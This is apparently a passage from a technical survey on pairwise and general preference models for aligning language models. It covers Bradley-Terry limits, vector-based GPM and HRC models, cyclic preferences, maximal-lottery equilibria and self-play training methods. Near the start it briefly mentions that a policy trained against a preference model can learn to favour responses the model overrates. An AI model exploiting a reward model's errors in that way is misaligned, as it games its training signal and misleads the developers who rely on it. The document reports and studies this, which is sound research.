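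Pair classifiers also take more computation to run. Comparing 16 candidate responses with one another takes 120 runs, one for each pair, whereas a scalar reward model needs 16. Running each pair in both orders raises the total to 240. For 64 candidates there are 2,016 pairs. Each input is also longer because it contains two responses. This makes pair classifiers impractical for systems that generate many answers and keep the best.

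Models that score pairs may also need more data. Suppose 16 responses are evenly matched and annotators compare every pair ten times. A model that treats each pair separately estimates each win rate from ten verdicts, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Bradley-Terry estimates each response's score from the 150 verdicts involving it, which reduces the standard error of a predicted win rate to about 6 points. The ratio of the first error to the second grows with the square root of the number of responses.

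Bradley-Terry's advantage depends on its assumptions being right, and a neural network can recover some of that advantage by generalising across similar pairs. But Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a policy trained against a preference model can learn to favour the responses that the model overrates.

### Replacing the score with a vector

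The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, avoids most of the computation needed to score every pair. It processes each response once, as a scalar reward model does, but outputs a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. Sixteen candidates still form 120 pairs, but the language model runs only 16 times, and comparing the vectors takes negligible computation.

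The formula has to meet one requirement. If A beats B with probability $p$, B must beat A with probability $1-p$, so swapping the responses must reverse the sign of the preference score. A skew-symmetric matrix, one that becomes its own negative when its rows and columns trade places, guarantees this. The simplest is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which rotates a vector by 90 degrees. If response $i$ has the vector $\mathbf v_i=(a_i,b_i)$, its preference score against response $j$ is the inner product of the rotated $\mathbf v_i$ with $\mathbf v_j$:

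$$s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)=\langle R\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_j\rangle=a_ib_j-b_ia_j$$

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. A response always scores 0 against itself, which gives a 50% chance, and the order of the two responses cannot affect which one the model prefers.

For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from $\mathbf v_i$ anticlockwise to $\mathbf v_j$. A response therefore beats any response less than 180 degrees ahead of it and loses to any less than 180 degrees behind it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reverses the sign in some of its formulas, which only reverses the direction that counts as winning.

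If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, which the logistic function turns into 70%. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 70% chance.

### More planes and a scale for each prompt

One pair of coordinates gives one plane. GPM can use several, and it weights them differently for each prompt $x$:

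$$s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j\,|\,x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}b_{jl}-b_{il}a_{jl}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of planes, and a small added network computes each weight $\lambda_l(x)\ge 0$ from the prompt alone. One plane might capture correctness and another style, so the network could weight them differently for a request for a proof than for a request for a poem. But training does not assign these meanings, because the data record only which response was preferred overall. With a single plane, a positive weight can change the model's confidence on a prompt but not which response wins.

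The developers rescale every vector to length 1 across all its coordinates, which keeps scores bounded and training stable. Without further scaling, no score could exceed 1, so the model could never give a response more than a 73% chance of winning. The training loss therefore divides the score by 0.1. With this factor and a weight of 1, the three vectors in the example would give win rates of 99.98% instead of 70%.

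Bradley-Terry is a special case. If every response has the vector $(r_i,1)$, the formula gives

$$s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)=r_i\cdot 1-1\cdot r_j=r_i-r_j$$

which is the difference of two scalar rewards. All these vectors end on one straight line that misses the origin, so they cannot surround it as the vectors in a cycle do. Requiring length 1 rules out this exact form in a single plane. With a second plane, the model can put the leftover length into one coordinate, set the other to zero and leave the score unchanged.

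The developers also prove an expressiveness theorem: for any finite list of responses, some set of vectors reproduces every preference score exactly, whatever cycles the scores contain. The construction is short. Give each response its own plane. In that plane, its first coordinate is 1, and in every other plane it is 0. Its second coordinate in response $m$'s plane is half the score by which $m$ beats it. When the formula compares $i$ with $j$, every plane except theirs contributes nothing, which leaves

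$$\tfrac12 s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)-\tfrac12 s(y_j\text{ beats }y_i)=s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)$$

This uses twice as many coordinates as there are responses. A second theorem shows that one coordinate per response is enough when the number of responses is even, so 16 coordinates can represent any pattern of scores among 16 responses. The models in the experiments used two to eight coordinates. They also had to compute vectors for responses they had never seen, which the theorem does not cover, so it doesn't show how well a small trained model will do.

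The mathematics behind these models is older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of vNM utility that gives a skew-symmetric score to each pair of gambles. The score between two gambles is the average of the scores between their possible outcomes. If each outcome score is a difference of utilities, the average is a difference of expected utilities, as in vNM theory. Otherwise, the score between two gambles is still an average, but the scores may not produce a ranking of the gambles.

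Unlike a pair classifier, GPM encodes the two responses separately, so it cannot check one against the other, for instance to detect that two proofs diverge at the fourth line. Each response's vector must therefore contain everything relevant to any future comparison.

### Why a cycle leaves no room for a winner

Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. For example, D might be correct while the others are wrong in different ways. With a single plane, GPM cannot represent this. The vectors for A, B and C are equally long and evenly spaced, so they add up to zero. D's scores against them must therefore also add up to zero:

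$$s(D\text{ beats }A)+s(D\text{ beats }B)+s(D\text{ beats }C)=0$$

D's scores against the three responses cannot all be positive, so if D beats one of them it must lose to another. Making D's vector longer doesn't help, since that multiplies all three scores by the same amount. When all the vectors lie in a single plane, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because it beats only those whose vectors lie within the 180 degrees ahead of its own, and the vectors in a cycle go all the way round the circle.

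Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this limit and show that two planes can overcome it. One plane holds the cycle among A, B and C. In the other, A, B and C share a vector, and D's vector is 90 degrees behind it. A, B and C then tie with each other there, so their cycle is unaffected, while D beats all three.

They also claim that, however many planes a GPM has, some cycle will leave no room for a winner. Their proof copies the same cycle into every plane. But a model could represent that cycle in one plane and use another for the winner, so the proof shows only that some arrangements of the cycle leave no room for a winner. A set of scores complex enough to need all the planes could still leave none for a winner.

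Their solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), presented at ICML in 2026. It adds an ordinary scalar reward to the GPM score:

$$s(y_i\text{ beats }y_j)=\underbrace{r(y_i)-r(y_j)}_{\text{ranking}}+\underbrace{\mathbf v_i^{\top}W\mathbf v_j}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. Give A, B and C a reward of 0 and D a reward of 2. If the cyclic term always lies between −1 and 1, D's score against each of the others lies between 1 and 3, so D wins at least 73% of the time wherever its vector points. The cycle among A, B and C remains.

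This works only if the reward gap can exceed the largest cyclic score. As implemented, HRC limits rewards to a fixed range and multiplies the cyclic term by a prompt-dependent weight, so the guarantee depends on that range and weight.

A GPM with one more plane can represent everything HRC can, because HRC's scalar reward is the Bradley-Terry special case in a plane of its own. HRC may still help in training, because the model no longer has to learn the ranking within a set of vectors.

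### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

HRC's design follows a result from game theory that any set of preference scores splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For a pair of responses, the ranking part is the difference between their average scores against a reference population of responses. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero for every response. The split is unique for a given population.

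Among the three responses from the first section, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, so the preference scores are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.85. Each response's average score against all three, counting 0 against itself, is 0.45 for A, 0.15 for C and −0.60 for B.

| Comparison | Preference score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
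| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

The ranking part puts A first, C second and B last, the same order as Bradley-Terry. The cyclic part has the same size at every step around the loop, and alone it would make each response beat the next 76% of the time. HRC can reproduce all three win rates exactly by using the averages as rewards and placing the vectors 120 degrees apart with a weight of 1.33.

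Like Bradley-Terry scores, the split depends on which responses are in the population.

HRC's vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Response $i$'s average score from this term over opponents is $\mathbf v_i^{\top}W\mathbf m$, where $\mathbf m$ is the mean vector. If $\mathbf m$ is not zero, this average can differ between responses, which amounts to a second ranking. Huang and colleagues make every vector the same length and assume the vectors spread evenly in all directions, which would make the mean zero.

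The trained vectors did not meet this condition. For an HRC built on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B-it, their mean was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, on a scale where 0 means the vectors cancel out and 1 means they all point the same way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore have absorbed some of the ranking.

This does not necessarily make HRC's predictions worse, but the size of its cyclic term does not measure how cyclic the preferences are. Developers could correct the split after training, without changing the predictions, by subtracting the mean from every vector and moving the ranking this exposes into the scalar reward.

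### Accuracy on constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested GPM on preference cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each cycle involves three responses to the same prompt where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C beat A on honesty or a third attribute. The paper recorded each of these comparisons as an overall preference. The four resulting datasets have 216 to 363 instances each.

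GPM predicted the preferences with 100% accuracy on all four cyclic datasets, while Bradley-Terry scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The GPM paper compares Bradley-Terry to random guessing, but a scalar reward can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, which limits its accuracy to about 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry scores are close to that limit.

The models trained for 50 passes over these small datasets. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same data, so the perfect score doesn't show that GPM can recognise cycles on new prompts.

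Huang and colleagues built similar cycles and added a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to identify the winner, which was enough to get three of the six pairs right but left accuracy on the other three at chance. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a GPM with two planes and finished with higher accuracy. A GPM with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from its geometry.

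In both studies, the researchers created the cycles by switching attributes between comparisons. No annotator read the three responses and expressed a cyclic preference. The tests show that GPM and HRC can represent cycles, but not that real preference data require this ability.

### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

In RewardBench, a model chooses between a better and a worse response to a prompt. RewardBench 2 is harder, and the model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork preference collection, starting from Gemma-2B-it or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For GPM and HRC, it gives the best result among the vector sizes tested.

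| Benchmark and source | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
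| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

GPM's most striking result, a 7.4-point gain over Bradley-Terry on the 2B model, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained the models. Bradley-Terry's score rose by almost 5 points, while GPM's hardly changed at the vector sizes both teams tested, so most of the original gain came from a weak baseline. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues divided the score by 0.1 when training every model, whereas the settings in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* list that step only for GPM. On the 8B model, the gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.7.

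Each RewardBench item has a better response and a worse one, so a scalar reward could in principle get every item right. Even a reliable gain on the benchmark would therefore not show that preferences are cyclic, and must come from something else, such as vectors being easier to train than a single score.

RewardBench 2 is closer to the problem HRC was designed to solve, because the correct response has to beat several others. On the 8B model, however, GPM did slightly worse with two planes (69.69%) than with one (70.08%), so it was probably not limited by having too few planes to represent a winner. HRC beat Bradley-Terry by 0.85 points overall. It scored almost 4 points higher on both factual accuracy and a category called Focus, but more than 4 points lower on mathematics.

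Huang and colleagues also emphasise HRC's result in the Ties category, which tests whether a model can treat several correct answers as equally good. HRC scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. Every score they report for this category is a multiple of 1/102, so the category probably has 102 items and the difference is one item.

HRC's lead of 0.85 points is weak evidence that separating the ranking from the cycle improves a reward model, because small changes to HRC's design shifted its average by about as much. On the 8B model, removing the prompt-dependent weights, the limit on rewards or the fixed vector length changed the average by between −0.97 and +0.58 points. The best result overall, 71.25%, came from a version without the fixed vector length.

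## What a policy should aim for when no response beats all others

With a scalar reward, the target is the response with the highest score. A pairwise preference model can also represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every response then loses to some other response, so training needs a different target.

### The preference game

One solution is to compare whole policies instead of single responses. Draw one response from a policy $\pi$ and one from a rival policy $\pi'$, and ask which is better. The policy's win rate is the average over all such draws:

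$$P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')=\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\text{ beats }y')$$

Munos and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, who each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin with first considering this version of the learning problem.

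No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees one half. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also calls this equilibrium policy a von Neumann winner or maximal lottery.

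### Solving the game for three responses

In the example from the first section, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. These win rates exceed one half by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Let the equilibrium policy play A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. If any response won more than half its comparisons against this mixture, an opponent could exploit it by always playing that response. The mixture that leaves no such opening satisfies

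$$\begin{aligned}0.4b-0.2c&=0&&\text{(A gains nothing)}\\-0.4a+0.1c&=0&&\text{(B gains nothing)}\\0.2a-0.1b&=0&&\text{(C gains nothing)}\end{aligned}$$

So $b=2a$ and $c=4a$. The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes them 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. The win rates against this policy confirm the solution:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{A: }&\tfrac17(0.5)+\tfrac27(0.9)+\tfrac47(0.3)=0.5\\\text{B: }&\tfrac17(0.1)+\tfrac27(0.5)+\tfrac47(0.6)=0.5\\\text{C: }&\tfrac17(0.7)+\tfrac27(0.4)+\tfrac47(0.5)=0.5\end{aligned}$$

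A scalar learner without a KL penalty would always play A, and a rival that always plays C would beat it 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy ties with every rival, including the scalar learner, so no rival beats it. But against an opponent that picks among the three responses at random, the equilibrium wins only 50% of the time, while always playing A wins 57%.

The probabilities don't measure quality either. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. So the more often A beats B, the larger the share of C, which beats A. If A improved to beat B 95% of the time, A's share would fall from 14.3% to 13.3%.

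*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states that always playing one option is a maximal lottery if and only if that option loses to no other, so the equilibrium needs to randomise only when every option loses to another. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward loses to no other, so the game and the scalar reward have the same solution. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the game, which makes the equilibrium unique.

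### A utility theory without transitivity or independence

The win rate is an average, so the game might look like expected utility in another form. It isn't, because the value of a response depends on what it is up against. The theory behind it is the generalisation of vNM utility described in the previous section, which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982 as skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. If $\phi(i,j)$ is the score of outcome $i$ against outcome $j$, the score of gamble $p$ against gamble $q$ is

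$$\phi(p,q)=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,\phi(i,j)$$

A person prefers $p$ if this is positive, prefers $q$ if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. In the preference game, $\phi(i,j)$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, minus one half.

SSB preferences are complete and continuous, but they can violate both transitivity and independence. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors. Independence would then require a coin flip between rock and paper to beat a coin flip between scissors and paper, because the two gambles share their paper half. The coin flips produce four equally likely match-ups:

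- rock against scissors, a win for the first gamble
- rock against paper, a loss
- paper against scissors, a loss
- paper against paper, a tie

The first gamble wins only 37.5% of the time, counting the tie as half a win. Replacing scissors with rock makes the gamble worse, even though rock beats scissors.

Preferences that break the expected-utility axioms can still satisfy a weaker condition called convexity, which means that if a person prefers $p$ to $q$, they also prefer any mixture of the two to $q$. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, cite a 1971 result by Hugo Sonnenschein that convexity and continuity guarantee a most-preferred option whenever every mixture is available. A best choice can therefore exist without transitivity, provided that randomising is allowed.

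Win rates between policies can also form cycles when a single annotator ranks all the responses consistently, an effect that Brandl and Brandt call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Suppose an annotator ranks nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One policy draws equally from responses 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine match-ups. The best policy is still to always give response 9.

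The equilibrium also depends on whether the game averages win probabilities or log-odds, which the General Preference Model from the previous section produces. In the running example, switching from win probabilities to log-odds would raise C's share from 57% to 64%. The comparisons alone don't determine which scale to use, because annotators compare responses, not policies.

### The equilibrium as a voting rule

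Voting theorists reached the same solution by asking how a group should choose when majorities form a cycle. Take 14 voters with consistent rankings:

- five rank A over B over C
- three rank B over C over A
- six rank C over A over B

A beats B by 11 votes to 3, B beats C by 8 to 6, and C beats A by 9 to 5. The margins of 8, 2 and 4 are proportional to those in the running example, so the maximal lottery again gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The original win rates were too lopsided to come from consistent voters, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that for any set of margins, some electorate matches them after rescaling, which doesn't change the lottery. A still has the highest Borda count, with 16 pairwise wins to C's 15 and B's 11, so a scalar reward would again put A first.

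The strongest argument for maximal lotteries comes from Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a transitive collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, compares two options using only voters' views of those two, and has no dictator. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose lotteries. Under their assumptions about how people rank lotteries, exactly one rule that treats voters equally satisfies Arrow's three conditions, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

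*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the preference game produces maximal lotteries if a tie counts as half a win. It also reports three simulations in which Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, named its favourite colour after training on 2,048 synthetic comparisons.

| Simulated voters | Scalar reward | Equilibrium training |
|---|---|---|
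| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| Three whose votes form a cycle | One colour, green in the reported run | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the second simulation, blue beats every other colour by three votes to two, but red wins more votes across all the pairs. Adding green changed the scalar learner's answer from blue to red, even though no voter had changed their mind about those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They mean Arrow's condition on collective choices, not Luce's condition on the odds between options. Bradley-Terry satisfies Luce's condition by construction, but the equilibrium breaks it. If A and B are the only responses in the running example, the equilibrium always plays A, but once C is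 available it plays B twice as often as A.

The simulations confirm the theory in a very easy case. The equilibrium learner received the actual share of voters who preferred each colour, whereas the scalar learner relied on a trained reward model. There were only three possible answers, so neither learner had to search the huge space of responses that a real prompt allows. Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that in a space that large, a single response is unlikely to beat all others. They suggest aiming for the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it.

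Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three nearly equal groups of annotators each care about only one comparison, and their combined preferences form a cycle. A scalar learner always gives response 1 if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and response 2 if it is slightly larger. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time.

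However, this diversity comes from the cycle. In the second simulation, 40% of voters like red best, but the equilibrium never plays it. Choosing a random voter's favourite would produce red 40% of the time. Like a scalar reward, the equilibrium also doesn't account for how much people care, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant information that matters enormously to a fifth of students.

### Objectives in which one answer responds to another

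Both players in the preference game choose without seeing the other's response. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make them take turns. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The Leader does best by choosing the response that loses least often to its strongest challenger. In the running example this is C, which loses to B only 60% of the time. The Follower answers C with B, B with A, and A with C.

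This design is meant to fix two problems with the equilibrium. Its answers are random, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where users need consistency, and training uses pooled preferences although each answer goes to one person. Suppose the preferences of three equally large groups form a cycle, and a user whose favourite is A keeps asking for new answers. Two draws from the equilibrium include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70%. With a Leader and Follower, the figures are 67% and 100%. But drawing from the equilibrium without repeating a rejected answer gives the same improvement, so this example doesn't show a need for a second player.

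Their experiments give better evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on prompts from a dataset of human ratings, and judged the results with a preference model estimated from those ratings. The Leader and a model trained towards the equilibrium were evenly matched, and each beat a scalar-reward baseline about 61% of the time. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time. When the equilibrium-trained model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, so training for revision seems to matter. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, revision raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark with an LLM judge, from 35.0% to 44.6%, but accuracy on a test of checkable instructions fell from 71.7% to 61.9%.

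Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that the equilibrium is too pessimistic, because it prepares for an adversary and it isn't clear that fine-tuning should. They propose repeatedly replacing the current response $x$ with a new one $y$, chosen with probability

$$P(x\to y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,s(y\text{ beats }x)}$$

where $s$ is a preference score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, a chain that uses log-odds and is currently at A moves to C 68% of the time, stays at A 29% and moves to B 3%. Over many steps, the share of time spent at each response settles down, and these shares become the target policy.

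| Objective | A | B | C | Win rate against its toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scalar reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Equilibrium | 14% | 29% | 57% | 50% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 36% | 24% | 40% | 45% |

Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are only slightly cyclic, the chain and the KL-penalised equilibrium are almost the same. The first step of the chain is then close to ordinary RLHF with each response's average preference score as its reward, and the second step makes most of the correction for cycles. The work is theoretical, and they leave implementation for later.

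Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to using the average win rate, because a response that half of people love and half hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. They keep the game but replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

### Whether cyclic preferences can be exploited

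The classic argument against acting on cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and has the preferences in the running example. The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B.
2. It will pay a small fee to swap what it has for something it prefers.
3. It considers each offer separately, without looking ahead or back.
4. A trader can offer the swaps one at a time.
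5. Ending up with the same thing and less money is a loss that no rational agent would bring on itself.

The agent trades A for C, C for B and B for A, paying the trader a fee each time. It then has A again, minus three fees, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The conclusion is that cyclic preferences are irrational.

The third premise is easy to doubt. An agent that sees where the trades lead can refuse the first one, although philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents that plan ahead. According to Brandl and Brandt, Fishburn objected that using money brings transitive thinking into an intransitive world. This objection is less convincing, because someone can have cyclic preferences over A, B and C and still want more money whichever of them they hold.

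Brandl and Brandt's own reply concerns the fourth premise. The trader offers two options at a time, never the full set of mixtures. An agent that could choose any mixture would choose the equilibrium and have no reason to trade it away. In the running example, every response and every mixture ties with the equilibrium, so the agent would not pay to switch to any of them.

The reply works only until the agent draws a response. If it draws A, it would not pay to draw again, because A ties with the equilibrium, but it would pay to swap A for C, and the money pump can start from there. To avoid the pump, the agent has to treat the draw as final.

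When a chatbot trained towards the equilibrium answers a prompt once, it samples one response and the exchange ends. A money pump requires a series of trades, so it is not a good reason to reject equilibrium policies for this use.

The argument is stronger against procedures that follow pairwise preferences one step at a time. In the running example, a Follower that starts from A and keeps revising produces C, then B, then A again, and the computation it uses corresponds to the fee. Releasing a new model whenever it beats the current one carries the same risk. A developer could replace a model that always answers A with one that always answers C, then one that always answers B, and then return to A, even though every release won its comparison. If the developer released the equilibrium policy instead, no replacement would beat it.

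### Whether randomising gives users worse answers

In the running example, the equilibrium gives users B two times in seven, although A beats B in 90% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry scores from the first section, the equilibrium's average reward is 0.41, compared with 0.69 for always giving A. Someone who receives B may reasonably ask why the system didn't give them A.

The objection depends on ranking the answers, and a cycle rules out any such ranking. Users who prefer C would make the same complaint about a system that always gave A, and C beats A in 70% of comparisons. For any fixed answer, a majority prefers some particular alternative. When one response does beat all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives it.

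This justifies randomising only if the guarantee is worth having. A developer who values consistency could always give C and accept a win rate of 40% instead of 50% against the toughest opponent. A developer who expects users to compare the answer with an ordinary alternative rather than the strongest one has a reason to prefer A.

A more practical worry is that the cycle may come from errors in the preference model. Suppose A actually beats C 51% of the time, but the model predicts 49%. A is then the best response, but the equilibrium computed from the model plays C 78% of the time, A 20% and B 2%. This policy still wins 48.4% of comparisons against A. In general, if none of the model's win rates is off by more than a given amount, the policy wins at least 50% minus that amount against any rival. Random errors of a point or two therefore do little harm, but a 20-point bias could leave the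 policy winning only 30% of comparisons against some rival.

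## Training a policy against a pairwise preference model

When there are only three possible responses, solving three equations gives the equilibrium policy. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers try to reach the equilibrium through repeated training. In each round, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, a pairwise preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. Researchers call this self-play because the language model competes against a copy of itself.

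### One update, repeated

Most of the algorithms approximate the same update, which game theorists call multiplicative weights:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\;e^{\,\eta\,P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)}$$

Here $P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)$ is the response's win rate against the current policy, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the running example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. The initial policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the step size is 5. The win rates against this policy are 56.7% for A, 40.0% for B and 53.3% for C. Multiplying these by 5 and taking exponentials gives 17.0, 7.4 and 14.4. Dividing each by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities, which are 0.44 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.37 for C.

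A gains the most because it has the highest win rate against an even mixture. But a policy that plays A more often is easier for C to beat. Against the new policy, A wins 50.2% of the time, B 36.2% and C 56.9%, so the next update favours C. B has the highest win rate once C dominates, and A has the highest again once B dominates.

| Updates so far | A | B | C | Highest win rate against this policy |
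|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | A |
| 1 | 44% | 19% | 37% | C |
| 6 | 3% | 5% | 92% | B |
| 16 | 5% | 82% | 13% | A |
| 20 | 87% | 2% | 12% | C |

After 20 updates the policy loses to C 67% of the time, which is worse than where it started. Starting near the equilibrium would not help, because each update there moves the policy about 13% further away on average. A smaller step slows this drift but does not reverse it.

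The average of the policies behaves much better. The 20 policies before the last one average out at 17% A, 31% B and 51% C, close to the equilibrium of 14%, 29% and 57%. No response beats this average more than about 52% of the time. The reason is that a win rate against an average policy is the average of the win rates against its members. Adding up $T$ updates therefore gives, for any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

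$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_T(y')}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}+\eta T\big[P(y\text{ beats }\bar\pi)-P(y'\text{ beats }\bar\pi)\big]$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average policy. Suppose C kept beating the average by a fixed margin. C's probability would then climb towards 1, the average would fill up with C, and C cannot beat itself. The standard theorem makes this precise. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so does the advantage of the best rival over the average policy.

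The average is awkward to deploy because a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each prompt. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider the storage and computation prohibitive and argue that a practical algorithm must bring the last policy close to the equilibrium.

### Turning the update into a training loss

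Taking logarithms of the update gives a target for the network:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)-\log Z$$

The trouble is $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 and requires a sum over every possible response. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from 2024, replaces $\log Z$ with $\eta/2$, the exact value when every response ties with the policy. In the first step of the example, $\log Z$ is 2.56 and $\eta/2$ is 2.5, so the approximation does little harm. SPPO then fits the network by least squares, lowering

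$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big[\hat P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big]\Big)^2$$

Huang and colleagues estimate $\hat P$ by generating five responses per prompt and averaging each response's predicted win rate over the five.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced General Preference Optimization (GPO) alongside GPM. GPO uses the average preference score instead of the average win rate and sets $\log Z$ to zero, so its target is the equilibrium of the log-odds game rather than that of the win-rate game.

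Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids $Z$ by working with pairs of responses. Subtracting the target for one response from the target for the other cancels $\log Z$, so the gap between their log-ratios should equal $\eta$ times the gap between their win rates. According to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), INPO fits the log-ratio gap between the preferred and the rejected response to a fixed margin instead of estimating the win rates.

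SPPO and GPO both guarantee that the average policy approaches the equilibrium at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate. GPO's proof assumes that scores are bounded and that the network can solve each round's fitting problem exactly. The published experiments with GPM and its successor ran for three rounds and evaluated the policy from a single round, usually the last. A theorem about the average of many rounds gives almost no information about that policy, so the case for these methods depends on their measured results.

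### Getting the last policy to settle

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, stops the circling by pulling each update back towards the starting model. INPO does something similar. In the notation used here, its ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ e^{\,\eta P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty in the game. Nash-MD goes one step further and makes the opponent a blend of the current policy and the starting model as well.

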